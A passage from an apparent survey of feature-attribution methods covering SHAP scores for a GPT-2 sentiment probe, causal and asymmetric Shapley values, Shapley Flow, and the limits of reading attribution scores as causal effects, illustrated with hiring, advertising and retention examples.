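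The SHAP scores explain the probe, but the test measures GPT-2, which doesn't use the probe. A feature may help the probe because it correlates with sentiment, even if the later layers of GPT-2 ignore it. Xie and Al-Moubayed call the scores correlational, but the scores do describe real effects of changing the linear probe's inputs. They don't establish whether those features have similar effects on GPT-2.

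The table shows how well the scores predicted the effects of steering 116 features:

| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |

*An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.*

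SHAP gave a modest indication of which features mattered but not of whether they made "wonderful" more or less likely. For the linear probe, much of this failure probably comes from how Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed scores over 2,000 sentences, using 100 other sentences from the same collection as the background. A linear model's scores depend on each feature's distance from its background average, so positive and negative scores should nearly cancel out. The sign of what remains, unlike the sign of the feature's weight, depends largely on which 100 sentences they drew.

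Scores for individual sentences predicted the direction of an ablation's effect better than averaged scores did, but not well enough to be useful. Among features active in a sentence, their correlation with the signed effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. Among the same features, they predicted the size of the effect no better than averaged scores for the linear probe, and worse for the neural network. They had seemed much better when Xie and Al-Moubayed included inactive features, which have no effect when set to zero.

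Scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated moderately to strongly with one another on the neural-network probe (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but none of them predicted the signed effects on GPT-2.

In a final test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew the source of each change in sentiment. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP scores distinguished features with altered activity from randomly chosen ones 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they deleted the one sentiment word in a sentence, the figure was 52%, although GPT-2's preference between the two words moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, so no single feature would stand out in the scores.

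## How can known causal relations among the features be built into the scores?

Changing one of a person's real features can change others, just as deleting one word from a sentence changes many of GPT-2's internal features at once. Marginal removal leaves these effects out of the scores. Conditional removal includes them, but it also includes correlations that arise in other ways, such as from a common cause. Several methods use a causal graph of the features to separate the effects from the other correlations.

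### Causal removal

Heskes and colleagues draw the removed features from the distribution that would follow if someone set the kept features by intervention in the world:

v(S) = E( f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ).

They call the Shapley values of this function causal Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues used almost the same formula to justify marginal removal, but they intervened on the model's inputs instead of the person's real features.

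In the hiring example, the data don't show whether gender affects lifting ability or whether recruitment through two agencies links them. The two explanations give different values for v({G}), the expected output when only gender keeps its actual value. If gender affects lifting ability, setting gender to "man" makes high lifting ability 90% likely, so v({G}) = 0.9. If the agencies explain the whole link, setting gender doesn't change lifting ability, so v({G}) = 0.5. For the man with high lifting ability, the same model and data therefore give scores of 0.20 for gender and 0.30 for lifting ability under the first explanation, but 0 and 0.5 under the second.

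The first pair of scores matches the conditional scores only because this model uses the effect, lifting ability, and not the cause, gender. If a model used only gender, conditional removal would give lifting ability a score of 0.20, because a strong applicant is probably a man, but causal removal would give it 0, because making someone stronger doesn't change their gender.

A causal Shapley value does not measure the size of a causal effect. Setting gender to "man" raises the expected output by 0.4, but gender's score is only 0.2, because it adds nothing when lifting ability comes first. The scores also depend on how far back the causal graph goes. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) describes a model that predicts cancer from smoking, where a person's genes affect whether they smoke. Adding the parents' genes to the graph changes the scores for the person's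 own genes and for smoking, even though the model and the person stay the same.

### Direct and indirect effects

When a feature joins the kept set, the model receives its actual value. Heskes and colleagues call the resulting change in expected output the direct effect. The features that are still missing may also change in response, and they call the further change in expected output the indirect effect. They average each effect over all orders of adding the features, as they do for the score itself.

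Suppose gender affects lifting ability and we add gender first. If we set gender to "man" but keep lifting ability at its ordinary distribution, the expected output stays at 0.5, so gender's direct effect is 0. If we let lifting ability change with gender, the expected output rises to 0.9, so the indirect effect is 0.4. Gender contributes nothing when we add it second, so its score is the average of 0.4 and 0, or 0.20, all of it indirect. Lifting ability's score of 0.30 is entirely direct. Marginal Shapley values, by contrast, include only direct effects.

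Heskes and colleagues argue for including indirect effects because people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. They trained a model on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared October 10 and December 3, 2012. Both days were about 13°C, which is cool for early October and warm for December, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal scores gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based on temperature. Causal scores attributed the predictions to both season and temperature, and explained the two days differently. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation more natural, but they didn't test it on users and recommend doing so.

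### How much of the graph is necessary?

Analysts rarely know the complete causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues require only a partial order. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and decides whether the correlations inside each group come from a common cause or from the features affecting one another. For the bike data, they used the long-term trend, the season and the weather as the three groups.

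To fill in a removed feature, the method uses the values of the features in earlier groups. If the features in a group affect one another, it also uses the kept features from the same group. If a common cause links them instead, it ignores the kept features from that group, because setting one would not change the others. The R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025) takes the same information as input.

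When all the features are in a single group, attributing their correlation to a common cause gives the marginal scores, and attributing it to mutual influence gives the conditional scores. However, the scheme cannot represent a hidden common cause that affects two different groups. Suppose the correlation between gender and lifting ability is due partly to gender's effect on lifting ability and partly to the agencies, so that setting gender to "man" makes high lifting ability 70% likely instead of 90%. The correct causal scores are then 0.10 for gender and 0.40 for lifting ability. Putting gender in an earlier group gives 0.20 and 0.30, and putting both features in one group with a common cause gives 0 and 0.5. To find the 70%, the analyst would need further data, such as which agency sent each applicant.

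### Putting causes first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use causal knowledge to choose the orders instead, averaging only over those in which known causes come before their effects. They use conditional removal. If gender comes before lifting ability, gender scores 0.4 and lifting ability 0.1.

Averaging over a selection of orders preserves efficiency, additivity and the dummy condition but gives up symmetry. Frye, Rowat and Feige think symmetry is too restrictive when one feature determines another, because an analyst may want to give all the credit to the cause.

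One can also combine their orders with causal removal. The table shows the scores for gender and lifting ability, in that order, for the man with high lifting ability:

| Method | Gender affects lifting ability | A common cause affects both |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| Asymmetric, conditional removal | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
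| Causal | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Asymmetric, causal removal | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.5 |

In the third row, gender gets credit even when a common cause explains its correlation with the other feature. The graph then gives no reason to put either feature first, so the method averages over both orders. In the order that puts gender first, conditional removal credits gender with the information it carries about the other feature.

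Adding an arrow that represents no causal effect can also change asymmetric scores. Heskes and colleagues use a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature scores 1/4. If the analyst draws a zero-strength arrow from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2, while the causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

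Frye, Rowat and Feige trained a neural network on census data to predict income, then computed asymmetric Shapley values with age, sex, native country and race ordered before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, worth about three percentage points of accuracy. Much of what the other features revealed about income was therefore predictable from sex.

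In another experiment, a model classified one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 readings, as seizures or not. With the readings added in time order, the scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25. Each recording began at an arbitrary moment, so the early readings scored highly only because they came first and left little for the later ones to add.

Placing effects before causes gives a test for discrimination. Gender may affect admission to a university through the choice of department, which many people would consider fair. Frye, Rowat and Feige put department before gender and check whether gender still adds anything to the prediction. They simulated one university that admitted 62% of men and 38% of women only because more women applied to the competitive department. In a second simulated university, unrecorded referrals also favoured men. Gender scored about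 zero for the first university and above zero for the second, whereas its ordinary Shapley values were non-zero for both.

This test can give a false alarm. Suppose most women apply to the competitive department, but only the strongest men do. Men applying there then have higher test scores on average than women, so gender predicts test score even when the department is known. Conditional removal would therefore give gender credit even if the model used only department and test score. Causal removal avoids this, because setting an applicant's gender and department doesn't change their test score.

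### Crediting arrows instead of features

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object that scoring each feature forces a choice between crediting causes and crediting their effects. Suppose the season affects rain and sprinkler use, these make the pavement wet, and a model predicts whether the pavement is slippery. Marginal scores give the season no credit, asymmetric scores give it all the credit, and causal Shapley values divide the credit between the season and the other features.

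Shapley Flow gives credit to the arrows of the causal graph. Each arrow carries a feature's value to whatever it affects. While an arrow is off, its target receives the feature's value from a background example instead. The algorithm follows paths from the first causes to the output, switching on one arrow at a time. When the output changes, every arrow on the current path gets credit for the change. The final scores average this credit over the orders in which the algorithm can follow the arrows.

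Suppose the background example for the man with high lifting ability is a woman with low lifting ability, and gender fully explains the difference in their strength. The output rises from 0 for the woman to 1 for the man. The arrow from gender to lifting ability scores 1, the arrow from lifting ability to the model scores 1, and the arrow from gender to the model scores 0. For any line across the graph that separates gender from the output, the scores of the arrows it crosses add up to 1. A line just before the model gives the ordinary scores for a fixed baseline, which credit only lifting ability, while a line just after gender gives gender all the credit.

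Wang and colleagues prove that only their method satisfies efficiency at every such line, additivity, the dummy condition and boundary consistency. Boundary consistency requires an arrow to have the same score wherever one draws the line. Their treatment of orders replaces the symmetry condition.

Wang and colleagues applied Shapley Flow to a model of survival trained on 9,932 people. For a 40-year-old compared with a background example aged 35, age raised the predicted risk by 0.10 under marginal removal and by 0.16 with asymmetric scores, but lowered it by 0.26 under conditional removal. The conditional score was negative because the person's magnesium level was typical of someone older than 40, so learning the actual age after the magnesium level lowered the predicted risk. With Shapley Flow, age raised the predicted risk both directly and through blood pressure. Wang and colleagues drew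 the causal graph themselves and call it an oversimplification. In tests on linear models, their method recovered every direct and indirect effect without error, but the correct answers came from the same graph as the scores, so the tests show only that the calculation works.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that, in an example like this one, the scores on the arrows leaving gender and those on the arrows leaving lifting ability add up to 2, twice the change in output. They also say that Shapley Flow ignores whatever a feature contributes independently of its causes. This second criticism seems less fair, since Wang and colleagues give each feature its own noise source to represent that contribution.

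Their own method fixes the value that one feature passes along one arrow and leaves its other arrows unchanged. It averages over orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it, then adds up the scores of the arrows leaving each feature. In the hiring example this gives gender 0.4 and lifting ability 0.1, the same as the asymmetric scores. Arrows with no effect can also change the method's scores, and in the example where exactly one feature must be 1, such an arrow changes them from 1/4 each to 1/6 and 1/3.

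An intervention is supposed to set an effect without changing its cause. For example, a training programme can make a woman stronger without changing her gender. Sun and colleagues reject causal Shapley values partly because they consider such an intervention incoherent, but this objection is weak.

Their main numerical example is also unreliable. The model outputs the larger of X₁ and X₂, where X₂ is X₁ plus noise. They compare the input (1, 2) with (0, 0) and report scores of 1.5 and 0.5, but set the noise to zero in some steps and average over it in others. If the baseline noise is zero throughout, each feature scores 1.

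### Explaining the outcome or its variation

do-Shapley values use the same interventions but replace the model's output with the real outcome Y, so v(S) = E( Y | do(X_S = x_S) ). For the hiring company, Y might be how well someone does the job. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes a known graph, and it allows hidden common causes as long as the graph and data still determine the effect of every intervention in the formula. Every combination of values must also have a positive probability. If all strong applicants were men, for example, the data would contain no evidence about strong women.

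*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) proves that identifying the effects of the d single-feature interventions is enough, so the effects of intervening on all 2^d sets of features need not be identified separately. It also uses the causal graph to reduce computation. If A affects Y only through B, setting both has the same effect on Y as setting B alone, so the pair doesn't need a separate evaluation. Depending on the graph, the number of sets left to evaluate ranges from d to 2^d.

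The sign of a score can depend on whether it is meant to explain the model or the outcome. A suppressor is a feature that does not help predict the outcome by itself but helps a model correct another feature. If a medical reading is the sum of a disease level and a patient's body temperature, a good model of the disease subtracts the temperature from the reading. According to *cc-Shapley* (2026), causal Shapley values falsely give a suppressor a negative score. That score would be false as a claim about the disease, but it would match how the model uses temperature.

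Intrinsic causal contributions, from *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020), measure how much each variable adds to the variation in a target beyond what it inherits from its causes. The players in the game are independent noise terms, one for each variable, which determine the variable's value together with its causes. Sun and colleagues point out that the graph and the data don't generally determine these noise terms.

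Suppose gender affects lifting ability in the hiring data, and we want to explain the variance of the model's output, which is 0.25. One possibility is that one person in ten has the opposite lifting ability to the one typical of their gender. Another is that one in ten is strong regardless of gender, one in ten is weak regardless of gender, and gender determines lifting ability for everyone else. Both accounts fit the four percentages exactly, but gender contributes 0.205 under the first and 0.18 under the second. In each case, lifting ability contributes the rest.

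The table summarises what these methods do with Shapley's four axioms:

| Method | What receives credit | Axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley values | Features | Keeps all four |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Features | Drops symmetry |
| Shapley Flow | Arrows | Keeps additivity and dummy, requires efficiency at every line across the graph, adds boundary consistency |
| Edge interventions | Arrows, then features | Keeps efficiency, additivity and dummy, but not symmetry |
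| do-Shapley values | Features, for the real outcome | Keeps all four |
| Intrinsic causal contributions | Noise terms | Keeps all four |

### Inferring the graph from data

All of these methods need a source of causal knowledge. Frye, Rowat and Feige warn that incorrect causal relations would cancel out the benefits of their method, and recommend having an expert check the relations. In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) infer the causal graph from the data instead.

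Causal SHAP builds a causal graph with the PC algorithm, which starts by connecting every pair of variables. The algorithm removes a connection if the two variables are independent after accounting for some of the others, then determines the direction of as many of the remaining connections as it can. Another algorithm estimates the strength of each directed connection. Causal SHAP then uses the graph to fill in removed features, multiplies each feature's score by its share of the estimated effects on the real outcome, and rescales the scores to the correct total.

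The multiplication makes a score for the model depend on facts about the world. Suppose a model adds two independent features that each contribute 1 to a prediction, but the first has three times as much effect on the real outcome. Causal SHAP gives them 1.5 and 0.5. This breaks symmetry and also additivity, since each feature would score 1 in a model that used it alone. Ng and colleagues say their scores keep the consistency condition, but their proof applies to the scores before rescaling. If the second feature contributed 3 instead of 1, the first feature's score would rise from 1.5 to 2 although its own contributions hadn't changed. Reversing that change would lower the first feature's score, which violates consistency.

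In one experiment, smoking and stress caused both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, while coffee had no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of 0, and KernelSHAP gave it 1.95. Ng and colleagues count the 0 as correct. It is correct about cancer but misleading about the model, which, judging by KernelSHAP's score, did respond to the coffee input. Causal SHAP gives 0 to every feature with no path to the real outcome in the causal graph, even if the model uses that feature. A hiring model could reject every woman, and gender would still score 0 if the graph had no path from gender to job performance.

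The PC algorithm recovered the correct graph here partly because smoking and stress are independent and both affect the same variables, a pattern that lets it infer the direction of the arrows. The hiring data contain no such pattern, so the algorithm couldn't determine whether gender affects lifting ability or the reverse. The algorithm also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so it can't account for the recruitment agencies. Ng and colleagues plan to replace it with one that allows for such causes.

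Real medical data provide only weak evidence that Causal SHAP improves on other methods. Ng and colleagues added features in order of their attribution scores and measured how well a random forest predicted two diseases. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the forest reached 0.8594 for irritable bowel syndrome with Causal SHAP's ordering and 0.8589 with conditional removal's. For colorectal cancer, it reached 0.6271 with Causal SHAP's ordering and 0.6263 with KernelSHAP's. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. Even a larger difference wouldn't show whether the causal graph was right, because the test measures only prediction.

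### When a correct graph is not enough

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Her credit played no part in the decision, but SHAP attributes the rejection about equally to her being a woman and her bad credit.

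The bank lends only to men with good credit, so this is the AND classifier again. If gender and credit are independent, causal removal divides the blame in the same way, because the causal graph has no arrows between them. A bank that checked credit first and gender second would make identical decisions, so no one could distinguish the two banks by their inputs and outputs, even though Alice's credit would then be the reason for her rejection.

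Urbaniak and colleagues therefore include the credit check in the causal model. They hold fixed the fact that Alice didn't fail a check and ask what would have happened if she had been a man. She would have received the loan, so her gender was the cause. Their method returns a graded score based on many such questions, but it requires a full probabilistic model of how the decision was made.

### Do indirect effects belong in an explanation?

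Basu distinguishes between asking why a model predicted cancer and asking what caused it to do so. He says the first question concerns only the features that affect the model directly, while the second also concerns their causes, such as genes that make someone more likely to smoke. Wang and colleagues add that existing methods already make unstated causal assumptions. This is true when someone reads marginal scores as describing people, but not when they read them as describing only how the model responds to its inputs.

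In a discrimination case, the direct effect of zero shows that the hiring model treats men and women with the same lifting ability alike. If lifting ability is a legitimate requirement, that may decide the case. If it isn't, the indirect effect matters, because the model passes on a difference between men and women that the company has no good reason to use.

But the indirect effect is a poor measure of the harm. Gender's causal score is 0 if the agencies explain the correlation, even though the gap in hiring rates between men and women is the same under either graph. A regulator can measure that gap and use QII to trace it to lifting ability without a graph.

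The graph matters more for deciding what to do about the gap. If women have had fewer chances to build strength, the company could offer training, whereas if the agencies are responsible, it could recruit elsewhere. To inform that choice, an analyst should report the indirect effect separately from the direct one, along with the evidence for the graph, because only the direct effect can be checked by running the model.

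## Can the scores show what causes an outcome in the world?

People who read attribution scores often want to change an outcome, such as sales or recovery from an illness, and not just a model's output. For example, a company deciding whether to advertise more needs to know how the extra advertising would affect its sales. Schwab and Karlen warn that CXPlain's scores don't show this kind of causal relationship, and the same warning applies to SHAP. A feature can score highly even if it doesn't affect the outcome, and a score of zero doesn't rule out an effect.

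### High scores without effects, and effects without scores

Suppose a company advertises more in regions where customers need its product more. A region's need is N, its advertising is A = N + noise, and its sales are Y = N, so advertising has no effect on sales. N and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The company has no data on need and predicts sales from advertising alone. Since A and Y have covariance 1 and A has variance 2, the best linear model has slope 1/2.

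In a region with A = 2, the model predicts sales of 1. The average prediction is 0, so advertising scores 1.0. This score correctly describes the model, whose output would fall by 1 if A were replaced with its average. But if the company cut its advertising to the average, its sales would stay the same.

The opposite mistake can happen when a model includes a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts. Suppose half of a hospital's patients receive a drug (T = 1) and the rest don't (T = 0). The drug raises the level of a protein, M = 2T + noise, and a patient's recovery is Y = M. A model that receives both T and M can predict recovery perfectly with f(T, M) = M. Under marginal removal, the drug scores 0 for every patient because the model doesn't use it, but withholding the drug would lower a treated patient's recovery by 2. Causal Shapley values would give the drug some credit, but only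 0.5 for a treated patient with M = 2.

In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, advertising is causally irrelevant even though the sales model depends on it, and the drug is irrelevant to the hospital's model even though it affects recovery.

### Non-causes can outrank causes

In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) examine whether the size of a Shapley value is evidence about causal structure. Their scores measure how much each feature improves predictions over a whole dataset, using a new model for every set of features. They assume the data are faithful to a causal graph, which means variables are independent only when the graph implies it, never because two effects happen to cancel out.

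Under these assumptions, and with a suitable measure of performance, a feature is a direct cause or direct effect of the target if and only if adding it improves the predictions, whatever other features the model already has. So if a feature contributes nothing when added to even one set of other features, it has no direct link to the target. But the Shapley value averages these contributions, so a reader can't tell from the score whether any of them was zero.

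In one example, three independent causes add up to produce a target. The same causes also add up to produce a bystander, which neither affects the target nor responds to it. Each cause has a variance of 4, and the target and the bystander each have their own noise, also with a variance of 4. Performance is R², the share of the target's variance that a linear model explains:

| | Bystander | Each true cause |
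|---|---|---|
| Gain in R² when added first | 0.5625 | 0.25 |
| Gain in R² when added last | 0 | 0.125 |
| Shapley value | 0.255 | 0.165 |

The bystander has the highest score because it summarises all three causes. It adds nothing when it is added last, which shows that it has no direct link to the target, but this cannot be seen from the average.

An indirect cause can score higher than all the direct causes combined. In another example, the outcome depends mainly on whether two yes-or-no direct causes match. Either direct cause alone predicts the outcome correctly only 52.5% of the time, whereas an indirect cause that nearly determines both of them predicts it correctly 82% of the time. The indirect cause scores 0.219, and the two direct causes score 0.181 combined.

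Ma and Tourani call these possibility results and leave open how often such rankings occur in real data. The bystander's high score also depends on refitting the model for every set of features. If an analyst fits one linear model to all four features, the best coefficient for the bystander is zero, so its marginal SHAP score is also zero. The score is zero only because the data include all three causes. In the advertising example, the real cause is missing from the data, and marginal removal still gives advertising a high score.

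### When a partial dependence plot shows an effect

A model trained on ordinary data can reveal causal effects under some conditions. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes these conditions for partial dependence plots. To draw one, an analyst sets a feature to the same value for everyone, leaves the other features unchanged, records the model's average output, and repeats this for other values. The height of the plot at x_i is E( f(x_i, X_R) ), where R contains all the other features. This equals v({i}) under marginal removal.

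The formula matches Pearl's back-door adjustment, which calculates the effect of an intervention from observational data:

E( Y | do(X_i = x_i) ) = Σ over x_R of E( Y | x_i, x_R ) × p(x_R).

If the model's output equals the expected outcome for each combination of features, the plot shows the causal effect whenever the other features meet two conditions:

- Feature i does not affect any of them, directly or indirectly.
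- They block every back-door path, meaning every path in the causal graph that connects feature i to the outcome and starts with an arrow pointing into feature i.

In the advertising example, need creates a back-door path because it affects both advertising and sales. If the company measured need and added it to the model, the best model would be f = N, and the plot for advertising would correctly be flat. The hospital's model violates the first condition, because the drug affects the protein. Without the protein, the best model would be f = 2T, and the plot would show the drug's full effect of 2.

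One of these fixes adds a feature and the other removes one. Adding features can also create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose advertising (A) and sales (Y) are unrelated, and the company's data include profit, P = Y − A. A model can then predict sales perfectly by summing profit and advertising, and its plot for advertising rises with a slope of 1. Profit is a common effect of advertising and sales, so neither the plot nor the model should include it.

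The result for partial dependence plots also holds for SHAP when a model adds up a separate function of each feature. A feature's marginal SHAP score is then the height of its plot minus the plot's average height. Under the same conditions, the difference between the scores at two values of the feature equals the causal effect of changing the feature from one value to the other. When features interact, the score also depends on cases where SHAP holds other features at their actual values, so this equality does not hold in general.

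Zhao and Hastie applied these ideas to house prices in 506 areas of Boston. Prices hardly changed as the concentration of nitrogen oxides rose to about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and then they dropped. To read this causally, Zhao and Hastie assume that pollution doesn't affect any of the other features, which they acknowledge is a subjective judgement. The assumption seems doubtful, because those features include the social class of the residents, and pollution may affect who is willing to live in an area. They leave open whether the drop reflects a causal effect or some remaining confounding.

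A comparison of cars shows why the choice of features depends on the question. Japanese cars in the data travel much further per gallon than American cars, but American engines are on average more than twice as large. With engine size and the other features held fixed, the difference in mileage is much smaller. The raw difference estimates the total effect of a car's origin, including its effect through engine size, while the smaller difference estimates only the direct effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show direct effects and proposes another plot for total effects, in which the other features respond to the intervention. Both plots show effects on the model's output, so a causal claim about the real outcome still needs the back-door conditions.

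### A simulation of customer retention

SHAP's documentation includes a warning against causal readings. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and two colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service. They trained boosted decision trees to predict from eight features whether each customer would renew. The data omitted two variables that affected renewal: how much customers needed the product and how many bugs they encountered.

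Since Dillon and colleagues wrote the simulation, they could compare the SHAP scores with the true effects. The table shows five of the features:

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect suggested by SHAP | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive | No difference |
| Ad spend | None | Positive | It depends on usage and recent upgrades, which affect renewal |
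| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | Small and positive | Negative | Customers with less need receive larger discounts |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive but too small | Calls lead to other interactions, which take most of the credit |

The economy's score reflected its causal effect because the economy was independent of all the other features and of the missing variables. The other patterns don't hurt revenue forecasts, since customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, but they become harmful when someone uses the scores to decide what to do. Adding bugs to keep customers is obviously a mistake, but raising ad spend sounds sensible, so the company might discover that mistake only after spending the money.

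The score for ad spend is wrong even though the data included both of its confounders, monthly usage and time since the last upgrade. With unlimited data, the best model would ignore ad spend. But the training method favours simple models, and ad spend summarises both confounders in a single feature.

Dillon and colleagues recommend double machine learning for this problem. It estimates the effect of one chosen feature in three steps:

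1. Train a model to predict ad spend from its possible confounders, leaving out anything that ad spend affects.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Subtract both predictions from the actual values, and measure how the remaining variation in renewal depends on the remaining variation in ad spend.

Suppose the company in the advertising example had measured need. Need predicts all of advertising except the noise, and it predicts all of sales, so the method estimates an effect of zero. If each unit of advertising also raised sales by 0.3, the part of sales that need doesn't predict would be 0.3 times the noise, and the method would correctly estimate an effect of 0.3.

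In the retention data, double machine learning found no evidence that ad spend affected renewal (p = 0.85). For discounts it estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect was small and positive. It couldn't adjust for customers' need, because need wasn't in the data. For sales calls, adjusting for interactions would capture only the direct effect, so an analyst who wants the full effect has to leave interactions out.

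When the causal graph is uncertain, Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to adjust for a feature than to leave it out, because leaving out a confounder tends to create effects that don't exist. But adjusting for profit would also create a false effect. If advertising and sales are unrelated and equally variable, double machine learning with profit as a control would estimate that each unit of advertising raises sales by 1. The first step of Dillon and colleagues' method would exclude profit only if the analyst knows that advertising affects it.

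*Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) reports that adjusting for several confounders with double machine learning gave the correct sign for a causal effect in real retail data. A correct sign doesn't show that the estimate has the right size.

If an important confounder is hidden, the best solution is to randomise. The subscription company could assign discounts at random, so that they no longer depend on need. When it can't assign something directly, such as the use of a new feature, it can email a random selection of customers to encourage them to try it. Comparing the customers who did and didn't receive the email can show the effect of using the feature, as long as the email affects renewal only through use of the feature.

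### What a causal reading requires

To read a model's response to a feature as the feature's effect on the outcome, an analyst needs all of the following:

- The intervention is well defined, such as a 10% increase in advertising next month. It must also mean the same thing for everyone, and one person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome.
- The data include enough variables to block every back-door path, so there is no unmeasured confounding.
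- The model leaves out common effects of the feature and the outcome. It also leaves out mediators if the analyst wants the total effect.
- The groups overlap, meaning that similar people have different values of the feature. If only dissatisfied customers received discounts, the data couldn't show how discounts affect satisfied ones.
- The model accurately estimates the expected outcome for each combination of features.

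Accuracy on held-out data is evidence only for the last condition. Held-out data come from the same situation as the training data, in which nobody intervened, so they can't show what would happen if someone did.

If need and the noise in the advertising example are normally distributed, a second company whose advertising does affect its sales could have data with exactly the same distribution. Its advertising would have the same variance of 2, and its sales would be half its advertising plus independent noise with a variance of 1/2. The two companies would train the same model, measure the same accuracy on any amount of held-out data, and get the same scores for advertising. But two more units of advertising would raise sales by 1 at the second company and would not change them at the first.

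Choosing models by their accuracy can favour the wrong causal answer. At the first company, average sales would be 0 whatever level of advertising it chose. A model that always predicts 0 therefore gives the right causal answer, but its mean squared error is 1, compared with 1/2 for the model with a slope of 1/2.

Zhao and Hastie describe an algorithm that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The hospital had a policy of sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. The prediction could remain accurate as long as the policy lasted, but a hospital that used it to justify sending these patients home would put them in danger.

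Causal claims require weaker assumptions when they are about the model's output. In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) use methods for observational data to estimate how each input affects the output, assuming there are no unmeasured confounders. They point out that observational data alone can't test this assumption. An analyst who can choose the model's inputs can avoid the assumption by randomising them, as QII does, but the company can't randomise its past advertising.

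### Estimating effects first

Instead of explaining a predictive model and hoping that the explanation is causal, an analyst can estimate the effects of possible actions and then divide the total effect among them. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, do this with the Causal Attribution Score. The analyst lists the actions under consideration and gives each one a baseline level and a target level. For a person with features x, the value function is

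v_x(S) = E( Y | X = x, actions in S at their target levels, the rest at baseline ),

where the levels are set by intervention. The Shapley values of this function divide the combined effect of all the actions. To get a score, one takes the absolute value of each action's share and divides it by the sum of all the absolute values. This resembles do-Shapley values, but only the listed actions receive credit.

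Suppose a discount alone would raise a customer's chance of renewing by 10 percentage points, a phone call alone would do nothing, and the two together would raise it by 30. The Shapley values are 20 points for the discount and 10 for the call, so their scores are 2/3 and 1/3. If the company can afford only the call, it will gain nothing, despite the call's positive score. Georgiades and Varnava therefore advise anyone choosing an action to use the estimated effects rather than the scores.

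On eight simulated datasets with three actions and known effects, the method's average error was 0.107, compared with 0.173 for scores based on the effect of each action alone. The advantage disappeared when the actions didn't interact. But the test defined the correct scores as Shapley allocations of the true effects, so scores based on single actions were bound to do worse when actions interacted. The two approaches identified the most important action about equally often, 80% against 78% of the time.

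A related method, Feature-CAS, estimates how the effect of a treatment varies from person to person and then uses TreeSHAP to explain the variation. Georgiades and Varnava applied it to survey data on 9,915 people, with eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan as the treatment and financial assets as the outcome. Having an individual retirement account ranked second for predicting a person's assets but seventh for explaining differences in the effect of eligibility. In an experiment with 5,099 unemployed people in Pennsylvania, some of whom were offered a bonus for finding work, having exactly one dependent ranked 13th for predicting the outcome but second for explaining differences in the effect of the offer.

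Predictive scores can therefore be a poor guide to who benefits from a treatment. The Feature-CAS scores don't show what would happen if someone changed these features, and any errors in the estimated effects carry over into the scores. For one typical participant in Pennsylvania, the estimated effect on the logarithm of time unemployed was −0.075 in the main analysis but averaged −0.155 over five runs with different random seeds.

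### How researchers read the scores

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% of the papers treated the scores as evidence about the real outcome rather than about the model. Some of these papers used SHAP scores to identify the smartphone features that customers prefer or the causes of hotel guests' satisfaction. One recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

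The practice was less common in leading journals, where it appeared in 16.1% of 56 papers. The rate among the other 125 papers, some of which were unpublished drafts, works out to about 54%. Not every paper in the count made an explicitly causal claim, because the reviewers also included claims about how features and outcomes are associated. The figures cover only business research, so they don't show how common the practice is in medicine or other fields.

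People also misread what the scores show about the model itself, as data scientists did in the interviews and survey that Kumar and colleagues cite. Correcting that mistake wouldn't prevent the causal one, because a reader can understand that advertising raised a model's output by 1.0 and still wrongly conclude that it raised sales.

To find out how misleading the practice is, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, the correlations between them, and the amount of curvature and interaction in the true function. They then changed one feature at a time and checked whether its SHAP score moved in the same direction as the true outcome, which is a fairer test of direction than reading the sign of a single score. They also compared the model's ranking of the features with the ranking from the true function.

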